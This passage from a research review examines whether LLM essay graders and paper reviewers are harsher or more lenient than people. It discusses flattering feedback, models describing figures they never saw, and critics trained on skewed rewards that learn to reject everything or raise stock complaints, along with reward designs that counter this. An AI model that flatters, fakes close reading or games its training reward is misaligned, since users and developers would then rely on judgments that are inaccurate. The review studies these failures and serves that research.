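| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | +3.3 |
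| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.6 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +10.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −2.0 |

If successive rounds of training kept rewarding severity, newer models should usually mark lower. On the Portuguese essays, three newer models marked lower than their predecessors and two marked higher, so severity didn't increase steadily. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much more severe than its predecessor in Portuguese but slightly more lenient in English. A general tendency to give low marks doesn't easily explain this difference or GPT-4-turbo's opposite errors in Java and Python.

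Comparing model versions gives only weak evidence about preference training, because a new version can differ in pretraining data, size and every later stage of training. The hosting software may have changed too. Preference training could also have made every version equally severe, and the comparison would miss that effect.

If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 halfway through a year, its students' Portuguese essay scores would drop by 133 points even if their writing hadn't changed. Having both versions mark the same 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the 19-point change in Opus took about 100 essays.

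### Which qualities models mark low

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested how five open models score essays from three public collections. Two of the collections contain essays by English learners, with human scores from 1 to 5 for each of several qualities. The table shows the average difference between the human scores and those of Llama 3.1 70B, the most accurate model, when the prompt named the qualities without defining them.

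| Collection | Quality | Average difference from human score |
|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE | Cohesion | −0.12 |
| ELLIPSE | Syntax | −0.48 |
| ELLIPSE | Vocabulary | −0.55 |
| ELLIPSE | Phraseology | −0.74 |
| ELLIPSE | Grammar | −1.04 |
| ELLIPSE | Conventions, such as spelling and punctuation | −1.05 |
| DREsS | Content | +0.18 |
| DREsS | Organisation | −0.24 |
| DREsS | Language | −0.50 |

The model was strict mainly about correct language, and slightly generous about content. A model trying to look insightful would more plausibly attack an essay's argument than its punctuation. Kucia and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that the models may have held the writers to a native speaker's standard because the prompt didn't say they were learners.

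An earlier study supports this. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (Kundu and Barbosa, 2024) found that people tended to give higher marks to longer essays with more connecting words, regardless of spelling and grammar mistakes. ChatGPT and Llama gave lower marks than people did and seemed to take the mistakes into account. Since the models could reliably detect such mistakes, the disagreement seems to be more about how much the mistakes matter than whether they exist. If the models deduct too much for minor mistakes, that is closer to nitpicking than to inventing faults.

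The prompt also affected how severely the models scored. On the third collection, where each essay gets one overall score from 1 to 6, a full description of the scoring levels reduced Llama 3.1 70B's shortfall from 0.39 points to 0.05 and GPT-OSS 120B's from 1.47 to 0.68. These models had apparently marked low partly because the prompt hadn't fully explained what each score meant. On ELLIPSE, however, the full descriptions increased Llama 3.1 70B's average shortfall from 0.66 to 0.83.

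Models don't always give low marks. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), models that followed the official scoring guide for Estonian exam essays gave scores that always fell within the range of the human scores. Kucia and colleagues did not test whether the strictness they found came from the models' training data or from later tuning, so preference training could be the cause, but their results don't favor it over other explanations.

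### Praise and criticism in written comments

A model that gives low marks can still write warm comments. In *Beyond Score Accuracy*, Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026) analysed 3,041 short answers to computer science questions at a Spanish university. The answers had marks out of 10 and comments from an instructor and three models.

| | Instructor | DeepSeek | Qwen | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference from instructor's mark | | −0.55 | +1.28 | +0.06 |
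| Comments with praise | 64% | 84% | 87% | 78% |
| Comments that point out missing content | 78% | 89% | 60% | 63% |
| Comments that identify a misconception | 15% | 7% | 5% | 6% |
| Comments that suggest an improvement | 16% | 92% | 90% | 75% |

DeepSeek marked more strictly than the instructor but praised students more often. The contrast was clearest among answers the instructor had scored 2 or lower, where the models praised about half and the instructor praised less than a quarter. The instructor also identified misconceptions in 31% of these answers, compared with 5% to 7% for the models. Zhao and colleagues classified the comments by searching for words such as "incorrect", so they may have missed corrections that the models worded gently. Even so, the models' comments look more like flattery than a display of severity.

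Other researchers have found similar flattery. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) describes a model that, in feedback on statistics exams, told students "Good work" even when their answers were wrong. It connects this to Sharma and colleagues' evidence that preference training encourages sycophancy. *Evaluation of Large Language Models' educational feedback in Higher Education* (2026) reports that every model it tested included general praise in all 35 pieces of feedback analysed.

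Yet models can also leave out praise almost entirely. *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues, 2026) compared comments on single paragraphs of university essays, sorting each by its main focus. In a composition course, praise was the focus of 27% of the teacher's comments on first drafts, 38% on revised drafts and 85% on final drafts. For each of the six models, the figure was below 1% at every stage. On final drafts, Gemini 2 Flash mostly asked for more detail (47% of comments) or pointed out mistakes (34%).

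Of the essay feedback studies, this one comes closest to showing a critic that cannot approve of good work. But asking for more detail isn't contemptuous and may be justified, and the models may have taken a request for feedback on a paragraph as a request for improvements. The format probably also explains part of the conflict with Zhao and colleagues' results, because a comment on a whole answer has room for praise followed by advice, while a comment on one paragraph usually makes a single point. The models in Almousa and colleagues' study were old by 2026, and the comparison across drafts involved only one teacher.

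### False corrections and the effects of training

*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 61 experienced American teachers, who had written 3,021 comments on 448 school essays. Direct corrections, such as "Change 'their' to 'there'", appeared in 56% of the models' comments and 25% of the teachers'. The models asked students to connect their ideas or judge their own writing less often than the teachers did. This resembles the emphasis on grammar in Kucia and colleagues' scores.

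Tan and colleagues also checked whether comments were accurate, and a comment that invented or misdiagnosed a problem did not count. The share judged accurate was 100% for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, 95% for Llama 3.3 70B, 88% for Qwen 3.6 27B and 82% for the small model Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 89% for the teachers.

These figures probably overstate how well the strongest models did compared with the teachers. Three LLM judges assessed the comments, and a fourth model or a person reviewed them only when the three disagreed, so a false correction that all three missed went uncaught. LLM judges can be poor at recognising when a claimed fault isn't real. The judges also rejected some of the teachers' legitimate comments, including personal praise and abrupt corrections such as "comma after to". But the results give no sign that stronger models invent more faults, and if anything suggest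 the opposite.

The researchers then trained two small models to imitate the teachers' comments. Criticism was more common after this training than in the teachers' comments (29% compared with 19%), and so was praise (27% compared with 22%). The share of accurate comments fell to 75% for both models, from 88% and 82%. A model can therefore become more critical and less accurate than the people it learned from without any preference training at that stage.

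Tan and colleagues also trained two models with DPO, always using a teacher's comment as the preferred answer and a model's comment as the rejected one. The mix of praise, criticism and corrections stayed largely the same. This is one of the few tests to compare feedback before and after a round of preference training, but it can't show what happens when raters prefer severe comments, because nobody chose between the comments and the models quickly learned to tell them apart by style. Both models had also already been trained to follow instructions, which may have shaped their feedback before the test.

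### Whether the comments help students revise

If models' criticism mostly sounded clever but described faults that weren't there, it should improve essays less than a teacher's feedback does. Liu and Shi (2026), in *As effective as the teacher, but less motivating*, randomly assigned students to get essay feedback from a Qwen model, a teacher or neither. The teacher spent about 15 minutes on each essay and wrote comments of similar length to the model's, using the same criteria. A week after writing their drafts, the students read the feedback and revised their essays, and raters scored the revisions without knowing who had received which feedback.

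Among the 287 students analyzed, the model's feedback improved the revised essays by 0.60 standard deviations compared with no real feedback, and the teacher's improved them by 0.59. Most of the model's advice must therefore have been usable, although students could have ignored some false criticisms. The model's criticism doesn't seem to have discouraged students either. Those who got the model's feedback felt less motivated to write than those who got the teacher's, but more motivated than those who got neither.

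A model's suggestions can also improve feedback when a person checks them first. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, a trial with 354 economics students, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) gave some teaching assistants suggestions from a model, which the assistants could accept, edit or dismiss. Their students' revised essays were 0.50 standard deviations better than those of students whose assistants worked alone. The two groups of students did equally well on a later test of what they had learned. Because the assistants could remove false criticisms, the trial provides little evidence of how common these were in the model's suggestions.

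Lu and colleagues cite a study in which students who didn't know the source of each comment rejected more than 40% of a model's unfiltered feedback on their academic writing, but less than 20% of their instructors'. Any dislike of being criticized should affect how students judge both sources, so the gap suggests that the model's comments were less accurate or less relevant. It doesn't show how many of them pointed out faults that weren't there.

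*Revising with Humans and AI* found that English learners who received feedback from a model did better at revising their piece, but those who received feedback from a teacher did better on the next one. Direct corrections could explain this, since a student can copy a correction without understanding the mistake.

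## Paper review: whether models are harsher than human reviewers

Most models score scientific papers more generously than human reviewers do, and they are most generous to the weakest papers. A model that had learned to impress people by being harsh should give lower scores than humans, since a reviewer's job is to find fault.

In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) had GPT-4o review papers from three machine learning conferences. The prompts included each conference's guidelines but did not ask for leniency or harshness. On ICLR's ten-point scale, GPT-4o scored papers 1.6 points higher than people did, and 2.2 points higher if the paper showed signs of a language model's help. Its scores almost always fell between 6 and 7, whatever the paper's quality, so weak papers gained most. It scored even accepted papers about 0.7 points higher, even though ICLR accepts papers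 that its reviewers have scored highly, and a fresh opinion of such papers should on average be lower.

Human reviewers whose text showed signs of a model's help were also more lenient, but only by about a quarter of a point on most papers, and not on accepted ones. They may have corrected for the model's generosity, or used the model only to polish their wording after reaching a verdict. But when GPT-4o made final decisions from the human reviews, it accepted far fewer papers than people did.

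Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found that models' scores differed even less between weak and strong papers. Human reviewers gave clear rejections an average of 3.4, borderline papers 5.4 and clear acceptances 6.8. Two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, read the text of the same papers and gave each group an average between 7.0 and 7.2. Their scores went up when they could also see the figures.

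A model can seem more generous than human reviewers because it was given a better version of the paper. Authors revise their work after review, and the public version is often the revised one. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, avoided this problem by collecting 50 ICLR submissions before the revised versions appeared. Human reviewers gave these submissions an average score of 4.3, compared with 6.8 from GPT-5 and 7.9 from both Llama 4 Scout and a Qwen3 model. GPT-5 still ranked the papers roughly as the reviewers did, with a correlation of 0.62, but the other two models' scores had almost no relation to the human scores.

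Researchers who build reviewing systems also regard too much praise as the usual problem. The survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists overly positive and generic feedback among the weaknesses of models not specially trained to review. It describes one system, Remor, whose developers used reinforcement learning to reward criticism, relevance and practical suggestions. If general training already made models severe, developers would have little reason to reward criticism. However, such a reward could create a habit of harshness that general training did not.

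### Models that are stricter than people

Some recent models are not generous reviewers. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had three models review 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. A third had been rejected, a third accepted as posters and a third accepted as talks ("orals"), the category for the best papers. The table gives the median scores.

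| Papers | Human reviewers | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 4.0 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Accepted as posters | 5.3 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Accepted as orals | 6.5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

Gemini gave papers in all three groups significantly higher scores than people did. Scores from GPT-5.4 and Claude did not differ significantly from people's on rejected papers and posters, but were lower on orals. None of the models scored orals significantly higher than posters, and none used the lowest or highest score on the scale.

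A critic who wants to look clever might mark down the best papers, but regression to the mean, which also affected the essay comparisons, could produce the same result. New reviewers with the same standards as the original ones would score the orals lower and the rejected papers higher. GPT-5.4 and Claude matched the human scores on the rejected papers rather than exceeding them, so they may be slightly stricter on those papers than they look, and less strict on the orals.

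*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with human reviewers on 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. Most of the models gave higher scores than the human reviewers, with Llama 3.3 70B between 1.5 and 2.4 points higher. GPT-5.4 scored papers 0.45 points lower than the human reviewers for ICLR 2023 and 0.54 lower for ICLR 2025, and GPT-5.4 mini gave lower scores for all three conferences. The sample may exaggerate this strictness. The study drew its ICLR 2025 papers equally from rejected papers and three categories of accepted ones, so about three quarters of them had been accepted. A model that is strict mainly with the best papers will look stricter on such a sample than on ordinary submissions.

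OpenAI's models may have become stricter over time. GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave ICLR papers much higher scores than human reviewers did, while GPT-5.4 gave them similar or lower scores. The difference could mean that newer training rewards severity, or that the newer model flatters less or judges better. The studies also used different papers and prompts.

Models can also be too severe about particular subjects. In *LLM-REVAL* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), models wrote, reviewed and revised papers in a simulated conference that also included papers by people. The model reviewers gave low scores to human-written papers on subjects such as risk and fairness, even after several rounds of revision, although human judges considered those papers valuable. They also scored model-written papers above human-written ones on the same topics, but the human judges did not share this preference. A reviewer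 trying to seem insightful would have no obvious reason to single out papers about risk. The researchers cite earlier work suggesting that model reviewers give too much weight to limitations that authors admit. Papers about the failings of AI discuss limitations throughout, so the models may have mistaken the papers' subject for a fault.

### How far instructions change the score

A model's average score depends heavily on what the prompt says about the conference's standards. Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, had DeepSeek-V3.2 score 7,083 ICLR 2024 papers under ten sets of instructions. The table shows five of those sets. A rank correlation of 1 means the model put the papers in the same order as the human reviewers.

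| Instructions | Average difference from human score | Rank correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| The review form alone | +1.46 | 0.38 |
| A standard request for a review | +1.33 | 0.42 |
| A request for a critical review | +0.75 | 0.40 |
| Reviewer guidelines and advice to be selective | +0.20 | 0.39 |
| The same, plus past scores and an instruction to mark down | +0.05 | 0.32 |

The advice to be selective came from guidance for area chairs, who oversee a group of papers, and included choosing the lower score when undecided. This advice removed most of the gap between DeepSeek's higher scores and the human ones, but barely changed how well the model ranked the papers. The instruction to mark down brought DeepSeek's average score almost level with the human average but made its ranking worse.

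DeepSeek's high scores therefore seem to result largely from a lack of information about how selective the conference is. Kucia and colleagues found something similar in essay grading, where a fuller description of the scoring levels made models less severe on one collection of essays. In both cases, information about the scale brought the marks closer to human ones. So a model that scores papers two points too high or essays too low may lack information about the scale rather than have a bias towards praise or criticism.

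Human scores are also an uncertain reference. Two people who reviewed the same paper differed by 1.4 points on average, while DeepSeek, given only the review form, differed from a human reviewer by 1.8. But disagreement between reviewers largely cancels out over thousands of papers, so it can't explain DeepSeek's average excess.

### Longer lists of strengths and weaknesses

A model that gives papers generous scores could still write harsh reviews to seem insightful. People who compare answers in preference training mostly read prose, and few will have seen a model score a conference paper, so training could teach a model to write damning paragraphs without affecting its scores.

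Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026), in *PRAIB*, had five models review ICLR and NeurIPS papers. They split the human and model reviews of papers from 2025 into separate strengths and weaknesses and counted them. The table's last column is calculated from their averages.

| Reviewer | Strengths | Weaknesses | Weaknesses as a share of all points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.74 | 5.58 | 60% |
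| GPT-5 | 7.71 | 10.22 | 57% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 6.08 | 6.93 | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 6.66 | 7.06 | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.19 | 4.33 | 45% |
| OpenReviewer | 4.03 | 6.25 | 61% |

GPT-5 listed almost twice as many weaknesses as human reviewers did, but more than twice as many strengths. It made more criticisms mainly because its reviews were longer. All four general-purpose models devoted a smaller share of their points to weaknesses than the human reviewers did, and DeepSeek also listed fewer weaknesses in total.

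The exception is OpenReviewer, a small Llama model trained to imitate about 79,000 human reviews. Its balance of praise and criticism is close to that of human reviewers. If preference training pushed models towards criticism, we would expect general-purpose chat models, which have usually had such training, to be more critical than a model that copies real referees. The comparison is rough because the models also differ in size and many other ways.

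The length of the lists depends partly on the request. In a prompt that follows ICLR's guidelines, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez asked for strong and weak points and told the reviewer to be as comprehensive as possible. The procedure matters too. Fichtl and colleagues had GPT-5 write each field of ICLR's review form separately, and its reviews averaged 3,447 words, compared with 454 for people. When GPT-5 wrote a single report on each paper for the journal *Nature Communications*, its reports averaged 1,306 words, compared with 550 for people.

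In Fichtl and colleagues' study, the median GPT-5 review made 36 distinct points and the median human review made 11. To see whether the extra points had substance or were padding, the researchers checked how many of the weaknesses raised by a paper's human reviewers also appeared in GPT-5's review. For ICLR papers, GPT-5's review covered 52% of those weaknesses, while one human reviewer's list covered 27% of the weaknesses raised by the others.

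They then removed GPT-5's advantage in length by taking only as many weaknesses from its review as a typical human reviewer of that paper had listed, and averaging the coverage over every possible selection. At equal length, GPT-5 did about as well as a human reviewer. A weakness picked at random from its list was therefore roughly as likely to match a human concern as one picked from a person's list, which wouldn't be true if most of GPT-5's list were invented.

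GPT-5 also covered 46% of the human reviewers' concerns that the researchers' model classified as essential, but only 12% of the minor ones. This is some evidence that GPT-5 wasn't preoccupied with trivia, but the figures include only the points that people made, and GPT-5 could have added any number of trivial ones of its own. Such results also depend on what counts as a match. By Żurawicki and colleagues' method, GPT-5 recovered 93% of the weaknesses that human reviewers identified.

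### Complaints that fit almost any paper

Model and human reviews list different weaknesses. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez sorted the weaknesses in both kinds of review into 14 themes. Missing or weak comparisons with baselines, the existing methods that a new one is supposed to beat, came up more often in the models' reviews, while the amount of computation required came up more often in the human ones.

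In Li and colleagues' benchmark of 12 models, nearly all the models devoted a smaller share of their criticism to clarity than human reviewers did, with a difference of 15 percentage points for GPT-5.4. Several devoted a larger share to reproducibility, including GPT-4.1 mini, where the difference was 13 points. In Fichtl and colleagues' study, the models recommended an action for at least 97% of the weaknesses they listed, compared with 69% for people. The models were more likely than people to recommend new experiments or analyses, and less likely to recommend clarification or changes to the text.

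Many such complaints are safe to make about any paper, since no paper compares its method with every alternative and every experiment could be larger. In the inequality for when a claim raises a critique's rating, the probability that such a complaint is true is close to 1. It therefore earns credit even if the rater checks everything, and penalties for false faults don't discourage it.

This helps explain how a generous score can accompany a long list of faults. Suppose a review form requires a model to list weaknesses of the binary search function. The model might write that the function has no tests, no comments, no measurements of its speed and no comparison with Java's built-in search. All four complaints are true, but they would also be true of most short functions. The model then gives the function 8 out of 10, which is reasonable if those are its only faults, and never mentions the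 overflow. The weaknesses it listed had little to do with the score.

A stock complaint is evidence that a paper is weak only if the model makes it more often about weak papers than about strong ones. Suppose a model complains about missing baselines in 80% of its reviews of weak papers. If it makes the same complaint in 40% of its reviews of strong papers, the complaint doubles the odds that a paper is weak. If the rate for strong papers is also 80%, an editor learns nothing about the paper's quality from the complaint, even when it is true.

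### Whether the detail is a show of rigour

A reviewer who has read a paper closely can point to particular equations, tables and figures. Żurawicki and colleagues counted these references. GPT-5 made 2.5 per review and people made 2.3, but GPT-5's reviews were almost three times as long. Per 1,000 tokens, people made 4.2 references, GPT-5 made 1.7, DeepSeek 1.3 and Gemma 0.8. Qwen made 4.4, about as many as people.

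GPT-5's reviews look vague by that measure, but not by others. 76% of them discussed equations or formal results, compared with 43% of human reviews. Its ICLR reviews also scored as more fine-grained than the human ones on an automatic measure of detail used by Fichtl and colleagues. The label "generic" therefore fits some models much better than others.

When Alharbi gave the two open-weight models only the text of a paper, half of their reviews described figures the models had not received, although the instructions were to write "not assessable" in that case. This is the clearest example in these studies of a show of rigour, because the detail suggests close reading that could not have taken place. It isn't necessarily a show of harshness, since such descriptions can be praise as well as criticism.

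Yang, Thelwall and He (2026), in *Beyond Human-Likeness*, scored how fully reviewers argued for each weakness they raised, on a scale from 1 to 5. A bare assertion gets 1, and an assertion with evidence gets 2. A weakness gets 3 if the reviewer explains why the evidence supports the criticism, 4 if the reviewer adds wider support for that reasoning, and 5 if the reviewer addresses a counterargument.

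A false criticism can score well on this scale. For example, the criticism of the binary search that "The loop misses an entry" scores 1, but "The loop compares `low` with `high`, and a loop that stops when they meet never checks the entry they share" scores 3 because it gives evidence and a reason. Both are wrong, because the loop does not stop when `low` and `high` meet.

The researchers compared human reviews of 600 ICLR papers with reviews by Gemma 3 27B. One prompt gave Gemma standard reviewing instructions, and the other emphasised the concerns of an expert reviewer, such as whether the research is important and whether the evidence supports the claims.

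| | People | Gemma, standard prompt | Gemma, expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average argument score for weaknesses | 1.58 | 1.77 | 2.96 |
| Weaknesses about concepts, significance or limitations | 45% | 38% | 41% |
| Questions that guide the authors' revision | 44% | 36% | 31% |

The expert prompt made Gemma argue its criticisms much more elaborately, which a reader could easily mistake for deeper insight. But it only slightly changed how often Gemma raised the broader problems that people raised, and it made Gemma's questions less useful for revising the paper. Most of the extra elaboration came from the prompt, since Gemma's arguments were only a little more elaborate than people's under the standard instructions.

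Yang and colleagues did not check whether the criticisms were correct, so the better-argued ones may also have been more accurate. Gemma also labelled the arguments, and its labels agreed only weakly with a human check on whether a weakness contained reasoning (kappa = 0.31). Most of the main differences between people and the model with the standard prompt remained when the researchers used a Qwen model to write or label the reviews instead.

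Detailed evidence for a criticism can also be real. Kim and colleagues reprint a model's comment on a method for simulating molecules. The comment quotes the paper, the authors' code and the manual of a software library, and reports that the code crashes on a test input. It calls the problem "a material reproducibility risk, not a minor implementation detail". An author can check this evidence, unlike a description of an unseen figure. But the comment doesn't show that the authors' own simulations came close to such an input, so the fault could be real and its seriousness still exaggerated.

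### Whether the criticisms are correct

The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study accepted most of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, though a smaller share than for the best human reviewer. Most of the AI reviewers' incorrect criticisms came from unfamiliarity with a subfield's conventions, losing track of material spread over long papers and their supplements, or exaggerating minor issues. Only the exaggeration resembles finding fault to seem insightful. The other two are ordinary errors caused by missing context.

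About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms did not appear in the human reviews. Two AI reviewers of the same paper overlapped on 21% of their points, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. An editor who gets the same complaint from three models could therefore mistake a shared habit for independent confirmation.

Researchers who plant errors in papers know what a reviewer should find. *FLAWS* (2025) describes 713 planted errors, each undermining a key claim of its paper. GPT-5 located 39% of them when it could name ten suspicious passages. The scoring doesn't penalise wrong guesses, so a model could score well while constantly raising false alarms.

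Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but Litvak didn't measure false alarms either. Together the systems caught 93. The other seven were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Models often complain that a paper lacks something, such as a baseline or an experiment, yet here they overlooked information that was missing. Seven errors are too few to prove much, but the result fits the idea that some of those complaints are stock phrases.

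Alharbi's two models, which scored every group of papers at about 7, also missed most errors. Alharbi planted 145, for instance by changing a speed-up of 2.25 times to 2.5 times in one place while leaving the original number elsewhere. The models caught 12% with an ordinary prompt and 22% when told to cross-check the paper's claims. When they could see the papers' figures, they caught fewer errors but gave higher scores. Their high scores therefore seem to come more from missing the faults than from judging them unimportant. Both models were well behind the best available by 2026.

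In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured missed errors and false alarms. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and tested 12 reviewing systems. The errors ranged from a typing mistake to an abstract that contradicted the rest of the paper. One prompt asked only for a referee report, and another gave detailed instructions for checking the paper. The table shows the share of errors that three models caught in the astrophysics papers.

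| Model | Simple request | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 37% |

The researchers also had the systems review untouched copies of the papers. Most systems had a false-positive rate below 10%, and claims about mathematics were the main source of false alarms. Such low rates are hard to reconcile with a general habit of inventing faults. But the researchers counted only clear claims of error, not doubtful or debatable points, so a review full of stock complaints and exaggerated concerns could still have a low false-positive rate. They also used other models and automated checks to identify false claims, and these may have missed some plausible inventions.

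The strictest scorers may notice more errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the highest scores in Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez's study and caught the fewest errors in Zubeldia and colleagues' study. GPT and Claude gave lower scores and caught more errors, although Zubeldia and colleagues tested slightly newer versions of both. If the lower scores were only for show, we would have no reason to expect the stricter models to catch more errors. This suggests that some of the strictness is justified, but three models are too few to establish the pattern, and the two studies used papers from different fields.

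OpenReviewer shows that a model can sound like a critical referee without checking much. It lists about as many weaknesses as human reviewers do and refers to specific parts of the paper about as often, relative to the length of the review, yet it caught less than 3% of the planted errors in either field. Its developers trained it to imitate human reviews rather than rewarding it for impressing readers, so finding that a model sounds critical but misses most errors is not enough to show that preference training is responsible. Zubeldia and colleagues did not have human referees review the altered papers, so the people OpenReviewer imitates might have missed many of the same errors.

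## How to train and test a critic so that false criticism does not pay

A critic rewarded only for imitating referees or pleasing raters can learn to sound rigorous without checking anything. Developers can instead reward outcomes that a false criticism would spoil, such as a correct verdict or a successful repair. They also have to include sound work in the training examples, because a critic that sees only faulty work loses nothing by objecting to all of it.

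### Why a critic has to see sound work

Suppose a critic can either object to a piece of work or say "no serious fault". The table shows the average reward per piece for three policies under five training set-ups.

| Training work and reward | Object to everything | Approve everything | Judge correctly 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faulty, 1 point for objecting | 1.00 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Half sound, 1 point for objecting to faulty work | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 |
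| Half sound, 1 point for any correct verdict | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 85% faulty, 1 point for any correct verdict | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Half sound, 1 point for any correct verdict, minus 1 for objecting to sound work | 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

When all the work is faulty, a critic that reads carefully scores lower than one that always objects, because the careful critic sometimes approves work by mistake. Adding sound work doesn't help if the critic still gets nothing for approving it. Reading carefully becomes the best policy only once the critic gets a point for answering "no serious fault" on sound work, and it stops being the best policy if 85% of the work is faulty.

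With the penalty in the last row, the critic should object only if the chance of a serious fault is above two thirds, rather than one half. But a critic that judges correctly less than two thirds of the time would get more reward by approving everything, so if the penalty is too large for the critic's ability, the critic will learn never to object.

A critic should approve work by answering "no serious fault" rather than "no fault", since almost any work has a trivial flaw. If it had to call a corrected binary search either "faulty" or "faultless", it would have a reason to complain, truthfully, that `a` is a poor name for an array.

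Planting faults in programs, as OpenAI did for CriticGPT, also provides sound examples with little extra work, because the unaltered version of each program can go into the training set. Someone must check that version first, though. Farrag found 79 programs with hidden bugs in a set that had already passed an audit, and training on such programs as sound examples would penalize a critic for reporting real bugs.

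### Rewarding correct verdicts

The simplest reward gives a critic credit when its verdict matches the known answer. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, used this reward to train a model that checks solutions to mathematics problems. When about 75% of the solutions were wrong, the model quickly moved towards calling everything false. Training on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions fixed this.

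*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) reports a similar failure with code. When a model was trained on a set of programs of which 85% were unacceptable, its reward rose steadily, but its accuracy on new programs stayed between 56% and 58%, and it used its tools less. It had probably learned that rejecting programs was usually right and that running the code was wasted effort.

Even with balanced data, a correct verdict can come with a false criticism. Yang and colleagues showed a small model the correct solutions, had it write example critiques, and kept only those that reached the right verdict. When they checked two samples of 30 by hand, only 80% of the critiques in one and 77% in the other had accurate content. A reward based only on verdicts would give full reward to the inaccurate critiques too.

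*Beyond the Verdict* closes much of this gap by requiring evidence. If the program compiles, the critic gets most of the credit for rejecting it only if it supplies a permitted input that makes the program fail. The complaint that the binary search never checks the last remaining entry would get little credit, because no such input exists. But a true complaint about the overflow could also go unrewarded, because a test system might be unable to run the program on the enormous array that triggers it. The fix-and-test filter for code review has the same weakness.

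The penalties also set how severe the critic becomes. In another experiment, the researchers subtracted half a point whenever the model accepted a faulty program. On hard problems, the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 78% to 81%, but the model also rejected 37% of correct programs, up from 23%. A developer who worries only about missed bugs can therefore produce an overly severe critic even if no reader admired severity.

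### Rewarding better revisions

A critic can judge work correctly without showing how to repair it. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded a critic for successful repairs. In their method, CTRL, one model writes a program, the critic comments on it, and the first model revises it. The critic earns 1 if the revised program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise.

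Before this stage, the critic learned to imitate critiques written with access to the test results. For programs that passed, the instructions were to give brief positive feedback, so its training examples included approval. The table shows the outcomes on a set of difficult programming problems, as percentages of all programs.

| Critic | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs spoiled | Correct after revision |
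|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 7.9% |
| The original model, untrained as a critic | 2.3% | 1.8% | 8.4% |
| After imitation only | 3.5% | 3.0% | 8.4% |
| After CTRL | 4.7% | 0.9% | 11.8% |

Few programs were correct to begin with, so the spoiled ones are a larger share of the correct programs than they seem. Revisions based on the imitation critic's comments ruined 38% of these programs, compared with 11% for CTRL. Rewarding the outcome made the critic more useful and less likely to cause harmful revisions.

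False criticism does more damage when most of the work is already correct. On an easier set, where 78% of the programs started out correct, five rounds of comments from GPT-4o fixed 4.3% of all programs and broke 7.6%, leaving fewer correct than before. Five rounds with the CTRL critic fixed 3.2% and broke 2.4%.

CTRL rewards the critic when the final program passes the tests, whether or not the criticism is true. The critic therefore loses no reward for a nitpick if the revision still works, or for an invented bug that the other model ignores. The reward also misses harm that the tests only partly measure. On one set of problems, more programs passed overall after being revised with CTRL's help, but 16.6% of the revised programs ran out of time, compared with 10.5% of the originals.

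The penalty for false criticism therefore depends on how readily the reviser acts on it. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained the reviser instead of the critic. The model earned 1 point for correcting a wrong answer after criticism and 0.6 for keeping a right one, and it lost 1 for abandoning a right answer and 0.1 for staying wrong. The feedback was randomly hostile, neutral or supportive, so its tone didn't indicate whether the answer needed changing. This training is good for a model that receives criticism, but it would weaken CTRL's reward, because the critic isn't penalized for inventing bugs if the reviser ignores them.

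The size of each reward also matters. The version of *Critique-RL* that made its critic aggressive gave a reward of 1 when a wrong answer was corrected and only 0.2 when a right answer stayed right. If an objection fixes 40% of wrong answers and spoils 40% of right ones, objecting gives a higher expected reward unless the critic is more than 83% sure that the answer is right. If both rewards were 1, the threshold would be 50%. Roughly equal rewards made the critic too conservative, perhaps because most first answers to these grade-school problems were already right and leaving them alone was usually safe.

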